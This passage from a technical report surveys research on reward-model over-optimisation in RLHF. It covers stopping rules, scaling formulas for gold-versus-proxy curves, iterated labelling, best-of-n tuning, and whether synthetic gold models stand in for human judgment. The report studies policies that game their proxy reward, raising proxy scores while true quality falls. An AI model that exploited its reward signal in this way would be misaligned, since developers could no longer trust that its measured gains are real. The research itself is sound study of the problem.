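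The average error is easier to measure, because human ratings of the starting model's answers give an estimate before training begins. Coverage of the trained policy is also measurable in principle, since both models assign a probability to every answer. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the trained policy's average proxy-gold gap is at most √(C × ε²), where C is now that policy's own coverage coefficient. This guarantee holds without gold ratings during the run, but C is at least e raised to the KL distance. With a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound reaches 1 by 4.6 nats at the latest, and is useless from then on because the gap can never exceed 1. At 14 nats, the distance of one of the summarisation policies that Stiennon and colleagues adopted, the bound is at least about 110.

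### A stopping rule that needs only an error bound

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that uses an upper bound on the proxy's error and needs no gold scores. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with earlier steps counting more. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a many-sided shape. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's average reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The proxy's error is the angle θ between its direction and the gold reward's, after removing differences that no policy could affect.

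Training moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, and gold rises too if θ is below 90 degrees. Eventually the point reaches a face of the shape, where some frequency has reached its upper or lower limit, and training has to continue along that face. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower gold.

Suppose the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy's own direction. The gold direction could lie up to θ further away, so gold may fall if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, or in other words if cos φ is less than sin θ. The developer can read cos φ from the rate at which the proxy improves. The rule is therefore to stop when

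(proxy gain) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (the largest possible rate of gain)

If the angle θ between the proxy and true rewards could be as large as 30 degrees, training should stop when the proxy improves at less than half its maximum rate. If θ is at most 10 degrees, training can continue until the rate drops below 17% of the maximum. A known limit on θ therefore makes "stop when the proxy flattens" a guarantee rather than a guess from the proxy curve alone.

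Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids of at most 14 squares a side. Across many pairs of true and proxy rewards, the gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That figure depends on the worlds and rewards they chose, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens in language models. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it has to stop as soon as any gold reward within the permitted angle could fall, even if the actual gold reward would have kept rising.

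Applying the rule to a language model would be difficult. The situations are all the partial texts the model might write, so the developer could only estimate the frequencies from samples, which would be somewhat expensive and very noisy. Finding the angle is a more basic obstacle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest inferring it from the amount of training data or measuring it with expert judgements. But the angle also depends on behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, and judging ordinary answers reveals little about that behaviour. If the developer sets the limit too low, the policy may end up as bad as one trained without the rule. Setting it too high, or using a training method whose progress is less regular than the theory assumes, only makes the rule more cautious than necessary.

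### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A proxy curve can also flatten for reasons unrelated to over-optimisation. Razin and colleagues found that a policy learns slowly from a reward model when reward variance is low. Reward variance is the variance of the scores that the reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. RM accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still produce low reward variance by giving all the likely answers nearly the same score.

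Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average proxy or gold reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time in their bound is ten times longer. Reinforcement learning compares the scores of the policy's answers, so the learning signal is weak when those scores barely differ. The proof also rules out a slow start followed by a sudden acceleration, because the quantities that govern how fast the learning signal changes are small too.

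Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that gets nearly every ranking wrong can be fast if it gives one good answer a far higher score than the rest. The best reward model also depends on the policy. If two reward models each single out a different good answer, a policy that sometimes gives the first answer but almost never the second will learn quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. For these comparisons, Razin and colleagues assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer, and exact calculations instead of the samples used in real training. Best-of-n, by contrast, uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

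Their experiments suggest that the effect also occurs in real training. A large public reward model called ArmoRM supplied the gold reward. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order, which left it perfectly accurate but with a variance of only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against each. Training against the perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training against the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training against one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training directly on ArmoRM's scores, which had a variance of 0.256. In longer runs, the gold reward levelled off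 sooner with a proxy than with ArmoRM, and sometimes fell.

After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the negative sign for accuracy may not be typical. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several starting policies, the reward model that produced the largest gold gain depended on the starting policy.

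Unlike the other quantities discussed here, reward variance is easy to check in a real run. The developer already has several scored answers to each prompt and only needs to put different reward models on a common scale. When variance is low, a flat proxy curve may reflect a weak signal, so the policy could still have room to improve. High variance means the policy will move quickly, but not necessarily towards better answers. In the second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance for every starting policy produced the largest proxy gains, but it was inaccurate and those gains did not carry over to the gold reward.

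## Experiments that use a large reward model as the gold standard

Researchers can check a stopping rule or an error bound only on a run whose gold reward is known. The synthetic gold setup therefore uses a large reward model in place of the human, which means it measures drift from a model instead of from people. Because a model can score far more outputs than human raters can, researchers get a complete gold curve, covering every checkpoint of a run or every n in best-of-n, which no other method provides. By the earlier estimate, evaluating just six checkpoints with human raters could take about 59,000 comparisons.

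### Building the gold curve

Gao and colleagues borrowed their setting from InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. They used that project's 6-billion-parameter reward model as their gold model. They usually started with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy already trained on human-written answers.

The policy generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model scored both. The researchers always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred, even when the scores were close, because randomly drawn labels had given noisier results. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and held out 10% to measure the proxies' loss. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000, leaving out two smaller ones that did little better than chance.

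After centring every model's scores on the starting policy's average, the researchers scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. The labels showed only which answer the gold model scored higher, not by how much, so a proxy's score differences no longer corresponded to the gold model's confidence. To correct this, the researchers multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that brought its predicted probabilities closest to the gold model's. This rescaling does not change the order of the answers, so best-of-n picks the same ones.

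They then optimised the policy against each proxy, both with best-of-n and with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. For best-of-n, one large pool of N answers to a prompt is enough to work out the expected result for every smaller n. Sort the pool by proxy score. The answer in position i from the bottom wins a random draw of n answers with probability

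C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In a pool of three with n = 2, the top answer wins two draws in three, the middle one wins the third and the bottom one never wins. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the average over all possible draws, without any resampling.

### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula with two fitted constants, α and β, described the gold curve for each method. They wrote both in terms of d, the square root of the KL distance:

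Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The formulas use the square root of KL distance because KL distance behaves like a squared distance when the policy has changed only a little. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper fall. The constants are fitted separately for each method, so α does not mean the same thing in both formulas.

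For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. (Gao and colleagues mislabel this value of d as the maximum score in one chart.) In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes just under 148 samples. The table continues this example.

| n | KL distance (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
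| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen samples already give 90% of the possible gain, and going from 148 to 1,000 costs very little.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, the formula predicted the new gold scores well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. The reinforcement-learning formula had no equivalent test, although it also extrapolated well when they fitted it only to the early part of each curve. That formula cannot be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which is a drawback because the proxy score is the one a developer can see in practice.

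The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and gold scores on single prompts are much less regular. One prompt in the test set was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and best-of-30,000 picked a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

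A developer would find it hard to predict the peak by fitting α and β to human ratings from the early, safe part of a run, because β has little effect on the gold score there. In the example above, the gold score at 1 nat is 0.75. If β were 0.20 instead of 0.25, it would be 0.80, a difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation, but the peak would move from 4 nats to 6.25, and from 148 samples to about 1,400. The peak is even more sensitive to β in reinforcement learning, where it is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20.

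### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For best-of-n, both constants, α and β, changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit every proxy with the same α and a β that fell as the proxies grew, so a larger proxy mainly delayed and softened the decline.

More training data also helped, though the trend was less regular. Proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Repeating the same data did not help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, compared with 0.655 for one pass over 8,000 and 0.693 for guessing.

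Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation in these experiments. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better level than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL distance, with nearly the same proxy-gold gap. The larger policy did not find the proxy's weaknesses sooner, as a stronger policy might have been expected to. However, the experiments covered only two policy sizes, and the models were far weaker than current ones.

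Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. The gold score at a given KL distance was the same with or without the penalty, but the penalised runs settled at a shorter distance. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance, widening the gap between the two scores. A developer comparing two runs by proxy score at equal KL distance would therefore have preferred the penalised one, although its gold score was no better. This result may depend heavily on the training settings.

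Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score instead of KL distance. Reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

They also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and training data. This would be convenient, because any developer can measure validation loss before training a policy. They compared validation loss with the gold score at n = 1,000 and found what they describe as weak support for this hypothesis.

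### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Later researchers kept the idea of a gold curve but changed what they optimised and what counted as gold. Direct alignment methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the separate reward model. They train the policy to give the chosen answer in each labelled pair more probability, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one. The logarithm of that relative probability acts as an implicit reward, so there is no proxy score that a second model could inflate.

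In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs with direct alignment algorithms. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation task with three of these algorithms, each at seven strengths of the constraint that holds the policy near its starting point. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as KL distance grew. Runs with a loose constraint often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

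The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d (the square root of KL distance), did about as well. The results support a curve in d that rises and then falls, but they are not enough to choose between the two formulas.

The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest held up better. This need not conflict with the weak effect of policy size described above, because in a direct method the same network is both policy and reward model, and small networks make poor reward models. Unlike in a strict synthetic gold setup, people labelled the training pairs and GPT-4 judged the results. Some of the deterioration may therefore come from disagreement between GPT-4 and the labellers, which more training data would not remove.

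### Collecting new labels as the policy moves

Developers often collect fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what this should achieve. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the total d, and α and β stay the same in every round, then

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit over a single round is βd log k, so each additional round adds less. Additional rounds do not reduce any part of the gap that α accounts for.

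Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels for 1,000 prompts per round. The proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. The researchers scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen prompts every 300 training steps.

Besides average scores, they compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Take two proxy scores a and a′, two gold scores b and b′, and a function s that is large when two scores are close and small when they are far apart. Then

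MMD² = average s(a, a′) + average s(b, b′) − 2 × average s(a, b)

The MMD is zero when the two score distributions match, and grows as scores from the same model resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's. If one model scores every answer 0 and the other scores half of them −1 and half +1, the averages agree but the MMD is above zero. This matters because training favours the highest-scoring answers, and an average can hide errors in their scores. But the MMD doesn't depend on which score belongs to which answer, so it could be zero even if the models disagreed about every answer.

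In the first round, gold scores fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. Each new round narrowed the proxy-gold gap and raised the gold curve, with little gain after the third. The MMD still rose at large KL distances in every round, so over-optimisation shrank but did not disappear. Training the proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Training it on only the newest 1,000 prompts also beat the first round by a wide margin. The amount of data was the same, so the improvement must have come from labelling answers closer to the ones the policy now gave.

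Restarting the policy from its original state in each round gave the best results. Policies that carried on from the previous round began in an over-optimised state, and their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. The formula divides a fixed distance into short steps, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained past the peak every time, so their results don't quite test it. They do suggest that α and β stay constant only if each round stops early enough, and a developer without gold scores has to guess when to stop.

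### Finding the best n

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, worked out where the peak falls for best-of-n from the relationship between proxy and true scores. They replace each proxy score with its rank u between 0 and 1, as in the derivation of the KL formula. If r(u) is the average true reward of answers at rank u, then best-of-n earns the integral of r(u) · n·u^(n−1) over all ranks, and at the peak

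∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0

In one of their examples, true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the answer's percentile under the proxy, written as a fraction. True reward rises until about the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the top. If the maximum true reward is scaled to 1, the average is 0.19 for a single sample, 0.68 for best-of-12 and 0.27 for best-of-100.

Their main theorem says that as the number of samples n grows, the expected true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. If so, a developer who sees the true reward rise and then fall can safely stop. A decline from the start doesn't justify stopping, because the true reward may still turn and improve. The researchers state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose that, ranked by proxy score, the bottom 40% of answers are good, the next 59% are bad, and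 the top 1% are good except for the top 0.01%, which are bad. The chance of getting a good answer is 41% with one sample, 6% with five, 85% with 200 and under 1% with 50,000, so the curve turns twice. The conclusion holds if r(u), the true reward at each proxy rank, turns at most once, but checking that takes true scores across the whole range of ranks, including the very top.

HedgeTune, their method for finding the best n, solves the equation above, so it needs true scores for a sample of answers. They suggest getting these scores from a language-model judge or an expensive reward model. The developer needs the scores only for a single calibration, but still has to obtain them.

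They tested the method on a dataset from Coste and colleagues' work on reward-model ensembles, which has 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A gold model scored all 12.6 million answers, which no human study could do. The proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, in some cases with a quarter of the labels reversed. When gold reward rose and then fell, the method found the peak. Some proxies disagreed with the gold model from the start, and for those the best choice was not to select answers at all.

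### Larger gold models and newer optimisers

Apart from GPT-4, the gold models in these experiments had at most about 7 billion parameters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The aim was to find out how much a given amount of preference data can improve a policy, a relationship that Gao and colleagues had not managed to express in a formula.

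Their theory treats gold scores as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, then no policy within a KL budget of K nats can gain more than

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Moving more than roughly log(pM) nats from the starting model brings no benefit that the data can support. Doubling the data raises that limit by only about 0.7 nats.

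To test this, they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the peak of each gold curve. With noise-free labels, the peak gain followed √(log M) closely, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99. The fit was only slightly worse when they drew the labels at random, which changed a third of them. A plain log M fitted the smallest proxy's results about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the R² values imply. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a wider range of topics. They reweighted sampled answers to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning, and did not train any policies.

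Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did train policies. They averaged two 8-billion-parameter gold models and used proxies and policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Their main measure is the share of the proxy gain that gold does not match:

1 − (gold gain / proxy gain)

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the pair of models. Yet gold reward mostly levelled off instead of falling, and it never ended more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In one run, gold reward peaked at step 370, and nearly all the proxy gain after that came with no gain in gold reward. The share alone would not have revealed the peak. In case A of the invented run at the start of this report, the share is only 54% at step 300, when gold reward has already begun to fall.

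Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to their KL penalty. This agrees with the earlier finding that a penalty works like early stopping, since a run that settles near its peak does not go on to decline. However, their direct evidence is thin. One exploratory run with a weaker penalty fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, which is within the range of declines in the main runs.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a steeper fall. Its reward models are language models that read two stories and write a verdict, sometimes after reasoning. The gold judge has 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes on Reddit stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it had not seen. The researchers used it to relabel story pairs for training smaller judges, which served as proxies. They then trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters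 against these proxies with an online form of DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs for the judge to compare. Every 10 steps, they measured quality by Elo rating, which is calculated from the results of pairwise contests. They calculated separate ratings from the proxy's verdicts and the gold judge's. Because the two scales have no common unit, the size of the proxy-gold gap is unknown, but the gold curve still shows the peak.

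In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a reasoning judge of the same size rose to a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the policy at its peak to the final one about 85% of the time. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge peaked below 803 but was rated 542 at step 460, so someone comparing the two policies only at the end of training would have chosen the wrong judge.

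## Whether synthetic gold rewards stand in for human judgment

The curves in the last section show where a policy stops improving according to a model's scores. People might have put the peak somewhere else, or seen no peak at all. Gao and colleagues themselves give two reasons to doubt that these scores match human judgment. The first is that labels can differ from what people intend, and, as explained earlier, a synthetic gold setup cannot detect this gap. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The second is that reward models may share mistakes. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate an answer, that answer counts as an improvement in the experiment.

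Both problems would make synthetic experiments look safer than training on human labels. Other features would make them look less safe. The smallest proxy that Gao and colleagues used had 3 million parameters, far cruder than anything a developer would train against, so it may fail sooner. Researchers have to run the same experiment with people to find out which effect is larger.

### The same methods with people and with simulated annotators

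In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained models with several methods, first using language models as both labellers and judges, and then using people in both roles. Every method started from LLaMA 7B, an open model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers, and learned from comparisons on another 10,000 instructions. The judges then compared each trained model's answers to 805 new instructions with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. A model's win rate was the share of these comparisons it won.

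The human labellers were crowdworkers who had passed a 25-question test. To simulate them, the researchers wrote 13 annotator prompts for three OpenAI models (GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003). The prompts differed in format and examples, and two asked the model to prefer long or short answers. When the researchers used these prompts to label training data, they also flipped a quarter of the labels at random. For comparison, they tried a single GPT-4 prompt with no sampling randomness.

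The table compares these annotators. Agreement is how often an annotator matches the majority vote of three people. Variance is how often one annotation differs from the majority of three others from the same source.

| Annotator | Agreement with people | Variance | Over-optimisation seen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 66% | 0.35 | Yes |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 65% | 0.10 | No |
| 13 varied prompts | 65% | 0.26 | No |
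| 13 varied prompts, 25% of labels flipped | Lower, because of the flips | 0.43 | Yes |

With human labels and with the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell with further optimisation. With the single GPT-4 prompt they kept rising, and best-of-1,024 far outperformed reinforcement learning, which contradicts the human result. Someone who tested a method only against GPT-4 would have greatly overestimated how long it was safe to optimise. Yet GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, so a high agreement rate is not enough to show that a model can stand in for human judgment.

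The human results are less precise than the simulated ones. By the sample-size formula given earlier, 805 judgements per model can reliably detect only falls of about 7 points or more, although using the same instructions for every model helps somewhat. With human labels, best-of-16 won 51% of comparisons and best-of-1,024 won 50.7%, so the human result for best-of-n looks more like a plateau than a fall. It still differs from the GPT-4 result, in which performance kept improving with more samples.

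Few researchers repeat such a test because it is expensive. A thousand human comparisons cost $300, while the simulated pool cost $12 without the flips and $6 with them. The flips replaced half the labels with coin tosses, so the researchers paid only for the other half. Labelling the training data cost about $3,000, and each further model cost $242 to evaluate.

### What random label flips can and cannot imitate

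Dubois and colleagues suspect that over-optimisation with human labels comes partly from people's inconsistency, which makes the reward model worse. Their best-of-n tests support a role for noise. Over-optimisation disappeared when they removed the label flips from the 13-prompt pool, and it seemed to appear when they added flips to the single GPT-4 prompt.

However, the match with the human curve is partly a result of tuning the noise level. They tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced over-optimisation.

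Their variance figures allow a rough check on whether 25% is realistic. Suppose that an annotator picks the wrong answer with the same probability p on every pair. The majority of three such annotators is wrong with probability

m = p²(3 − 2p)

and a fourth annotator disagrees with that majority with probability

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)m

The pool's variance of 0.26 without flips implies that p is about 0.20. Flipping a quarter of the labels raises p to 0.35, for which the formula predicts a variance of 0.43, exactly as measured. Matching the human variance of 0.35 would require a p of about 0.27, and so a flip rate of only 12%. At a flip rate of 17.5%, where the researchers saw no over-optimisation, the simulated annotators would already be more inconsistent than people, with a variance of about 0.39.

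If this simple model is roughly right, random noise at the level found in human labels was not enough to produce over-optimisation in the simulator, so something else about human labels must contribute. One possibility is that human errors, unlike random flips, favour certain kinds of answer, such as long or confident ones, and a policy can learn to exploit this bias.

The distinction matters for remedies. If each label has a probability f of being flipped, the chance that it favours the first answer changes from P to

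f + (1 − 2f)P

If a fraction f of the preference labels is flipped at random, the better answer still wins more than half the time as long as f is below 50%, so enough data would recover the original ranking. When two answers are close in quality, flipping multiplies the signal in each comparison by 1 − 2f but leaves the sampling error about the same. The reward model therefore needs 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many comparisons, or four times as many when f is 25%. By this estimate, AlpacaFarm's 10,000 noisy comparisons carried about as much information as 2,500 clean ones. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, which is close to that number.

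More data averages out random label flips, but not errors that most annotators share. A remedy such as collecting more labels could therefore help much less with real people than in a simulator with random flips.

Noise isn't necessary for over-optimisation either. Gao and colleagues' labels contained no random errors, and their gold curves still fell. At least two differences from AlpacaFarm could explain this. Gao and colleagues used proxies smaller than AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, and they optimised harder, with up to 60,000 samples and with reinforcement learning that mostly had no KL penalty. In a setup like theirs, the proxy's errors come from its limited size and data instead of from inconsistent labels. Such a setup can be reasonable for studying over-optimisation once it appears, but AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 result gives a reason not to trust a noise-free experiment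 that shows none.

### Gains that people did not see

Dubois and colleagues also had people judge answers from the policies trained on simulated labels. This directly tests whether a rising synthetic gold score means the answers are getting better.

| Policy | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning, noisy simulated labels | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning, single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
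| Best-of-16, human labels | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning, human labels | 55% |

According to the simulated judges, reinforcement learning on the noisy labels had raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, but people saw no improvement. Training on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, where over-optimisation had not shown up, produced a clearly better policy. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since the simulator that better imitates how training on human labels goes wrong also provides labels that produce worse models. They recommend the noisy pool for comparing methods and a single consistent annotator for training a model that people will use.

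Random noise is one reason for the poor transfer, but the simulated annotators also differed from people systematically. The researchers compared the majority of four simulated annotations with the majority of four human ones, which averages out some of the inconsistency in both. The two majorities still disagreed on 38% of pairs for the 13-prompt pool and 33% for one of the best GPT-4 prompts. In the simple error model above, human error accounts for only part of this disagreement. A panel of four people is wrong on about 18% of pairs (with ties broken at random), so a perfectly consistent annotator who shared people's preferences would disagree with the panel that often.

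A policy can exploit differences between the gold model and human judgment even though it never trains on the gold model's scores. The proxy learns from the gold model's labels, including the mistaken ones, and the policy then learns from the proxy. If the gold model overrates bulleted lists, the proxy and the policy will learn to favour them too, and the gold score will rise. The experiment can reveal this only if it includes a judge independent of all three models.

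Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, studied which pairs of answers are most worth labelling, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and several rounds of DPO. PairRM, a public model that compares two answers, supplied the labels and the main evaluation. Because the policy might overfit PairRM's preferences, they also had GPT-4 judge the results. They call a model "hacked" if it improves according to PairRM but gets worse according to GPT-4.

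In one experiment, they compared three ways of spreading the labelling budget over three rounds:

| Labelling budget | Win rate, PairRM | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grows each round | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| Stays constant | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| Shrinks each round | 19.41% | 13.49% |

PairRM ranks the constant budget first, while GPT-4 ranks the shrinking one first. On the benchmark's 805 prompts, a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the disagreement over first place could easily be chance. Both judges rank the growing budget last, but PairRM puts it only half a point behind the best schedule. The check is mainly useful for catching large divergences. Yang and colleagues don't report whether any of their models met the definition of hacked.

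GPT-4 judged the policies' answers against answers it had written itself, and Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators prefer answers from the model they run on. This may partly explain why GPT-4 gave the policies lower win rates than PairRM did. It should matter less for comparisons between the policies, since they were all compared with the same GPT-4 answers.

### How the choice of gold model affects results

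Models from the same family tend to make similar judgments. When Dubois and colleagues measured agreement between every pair of their 13 annotators, the results clustered more by underlying model than by prompt. Thirteen prompts on three models therefore provide less information than thirteen independent annotators would.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the policy, the proxies and the gold model all came from the GPT-3 series. This is a concern because models with the same pretraining may detect and miss the same features of an answer. A GPT-3 proxy would then imitate a GPT-3 gold model more closely than it could imitate a person, and the experiment would understate the proxy-gold gap. But over-optimisation also occurs when the models come from different families, so shared pretraining can't be what causes it.

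*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Its proxies and policies came from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, while the gold model for policies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters was Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy and ordinary reinforcement learning, gold reward still collapsed while proxy reward kept rising.

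For larger policies of 2.8 and 3 billion parameters, they switched to GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI language model, as gold. The switch gives some idea of how much conclusions might depend on the gold model. The paper proposes a method called SignCert-PO, which gives less weight to an answer if a small change in the reward model would reverse whether training encourages or discourages it. It compares the method with Dr.GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm with no special protection, and with several rivals including BSPO, which changes how the reward model learns. These are the gold win rates against human-written summaries of Reddit posts:

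| Policy | Gold model | Dr.GRPO | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Skywork-Reward | 21.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Skywork-Reward | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | GPT-4.1 Nano | 63.6% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GPT-4.1 Nano | 89.9% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

BSPO beats ordinary reinforcement learning in both experiments that use Skywork-Reward as the gold model, but loses in both that use GPT-4.1 Nano. The change of gold model may explain the reversal, but the policies and proxies were also larger in the GPT-4.1 Nano experiments, and the two BSPO results at that size come from single runs. On AlpacaFarm's instructions, BSPO stayed slightly ahead under both gold models. Separating these explanations would require scoring the same policies with both gold models.

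Ono and colleagues also used the gold win rate to choose each method's training settings. This is fair to the competing methods, since all of them were tuned the same way, but a developer without a gold reward would have to choose settings differently. The results show how well each method can do with good settings, but not whether a developer could find those settings in practice.

Gold models in the other 2026 experiments described earlier had up to 70 billion parameters, but a larger gold model need not be closer to people. Researchers often pair a large gold model with small proxies to imitate how much more complex human judgment is than a reward model, but a difference in parameter count is an arbitrary measure of that complexity. AlpacaFarm suggests that this imitation can work poorly. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on labels from GPT-4, the most capable annotator in the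 study, showed no over-optimisation, but the same kind of reward model showed it when trained on crowdworkers' labels.

The weakness of a gold model trained on human preferences is that it can be over-optimised too. AlpacaRM, the gold model that Khalaf and colleagues used, comes from the AlpacaFarm project and was trained on human comparisons. When Dubois and colleagues used a reward model trained on human labels to select the best of n answers, the best n was around 16, and going to 1,024 brought no further gain in human approval. In Khalaf and colleagues' data, a proxy rather than AlpacaRM chooses among the 12,600 answers to each prompt, but a proxy that imitates AlpacaRM well will pick answers that AlpacaRM scores extremely highly. Scores that high may no longer track what people prefer, so the gold curve could keep rising after people had stopped seeing any improvement.

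### Rankings, curve shapes and peaks

The best evidence that synthetic results transfer is that simulated and human judgments rank training methods in nearly the same order. Across all the systems that Dubois and colleagues evaluated both ways, the rank correlation between simulated and human win rates was 0.98, where 1 means identical order. Those systems include finished models such as GPT-4, which the researchers did not train and whose position near the top is easy to predict. For the six models they trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94, with one neighbouring pair swapped.

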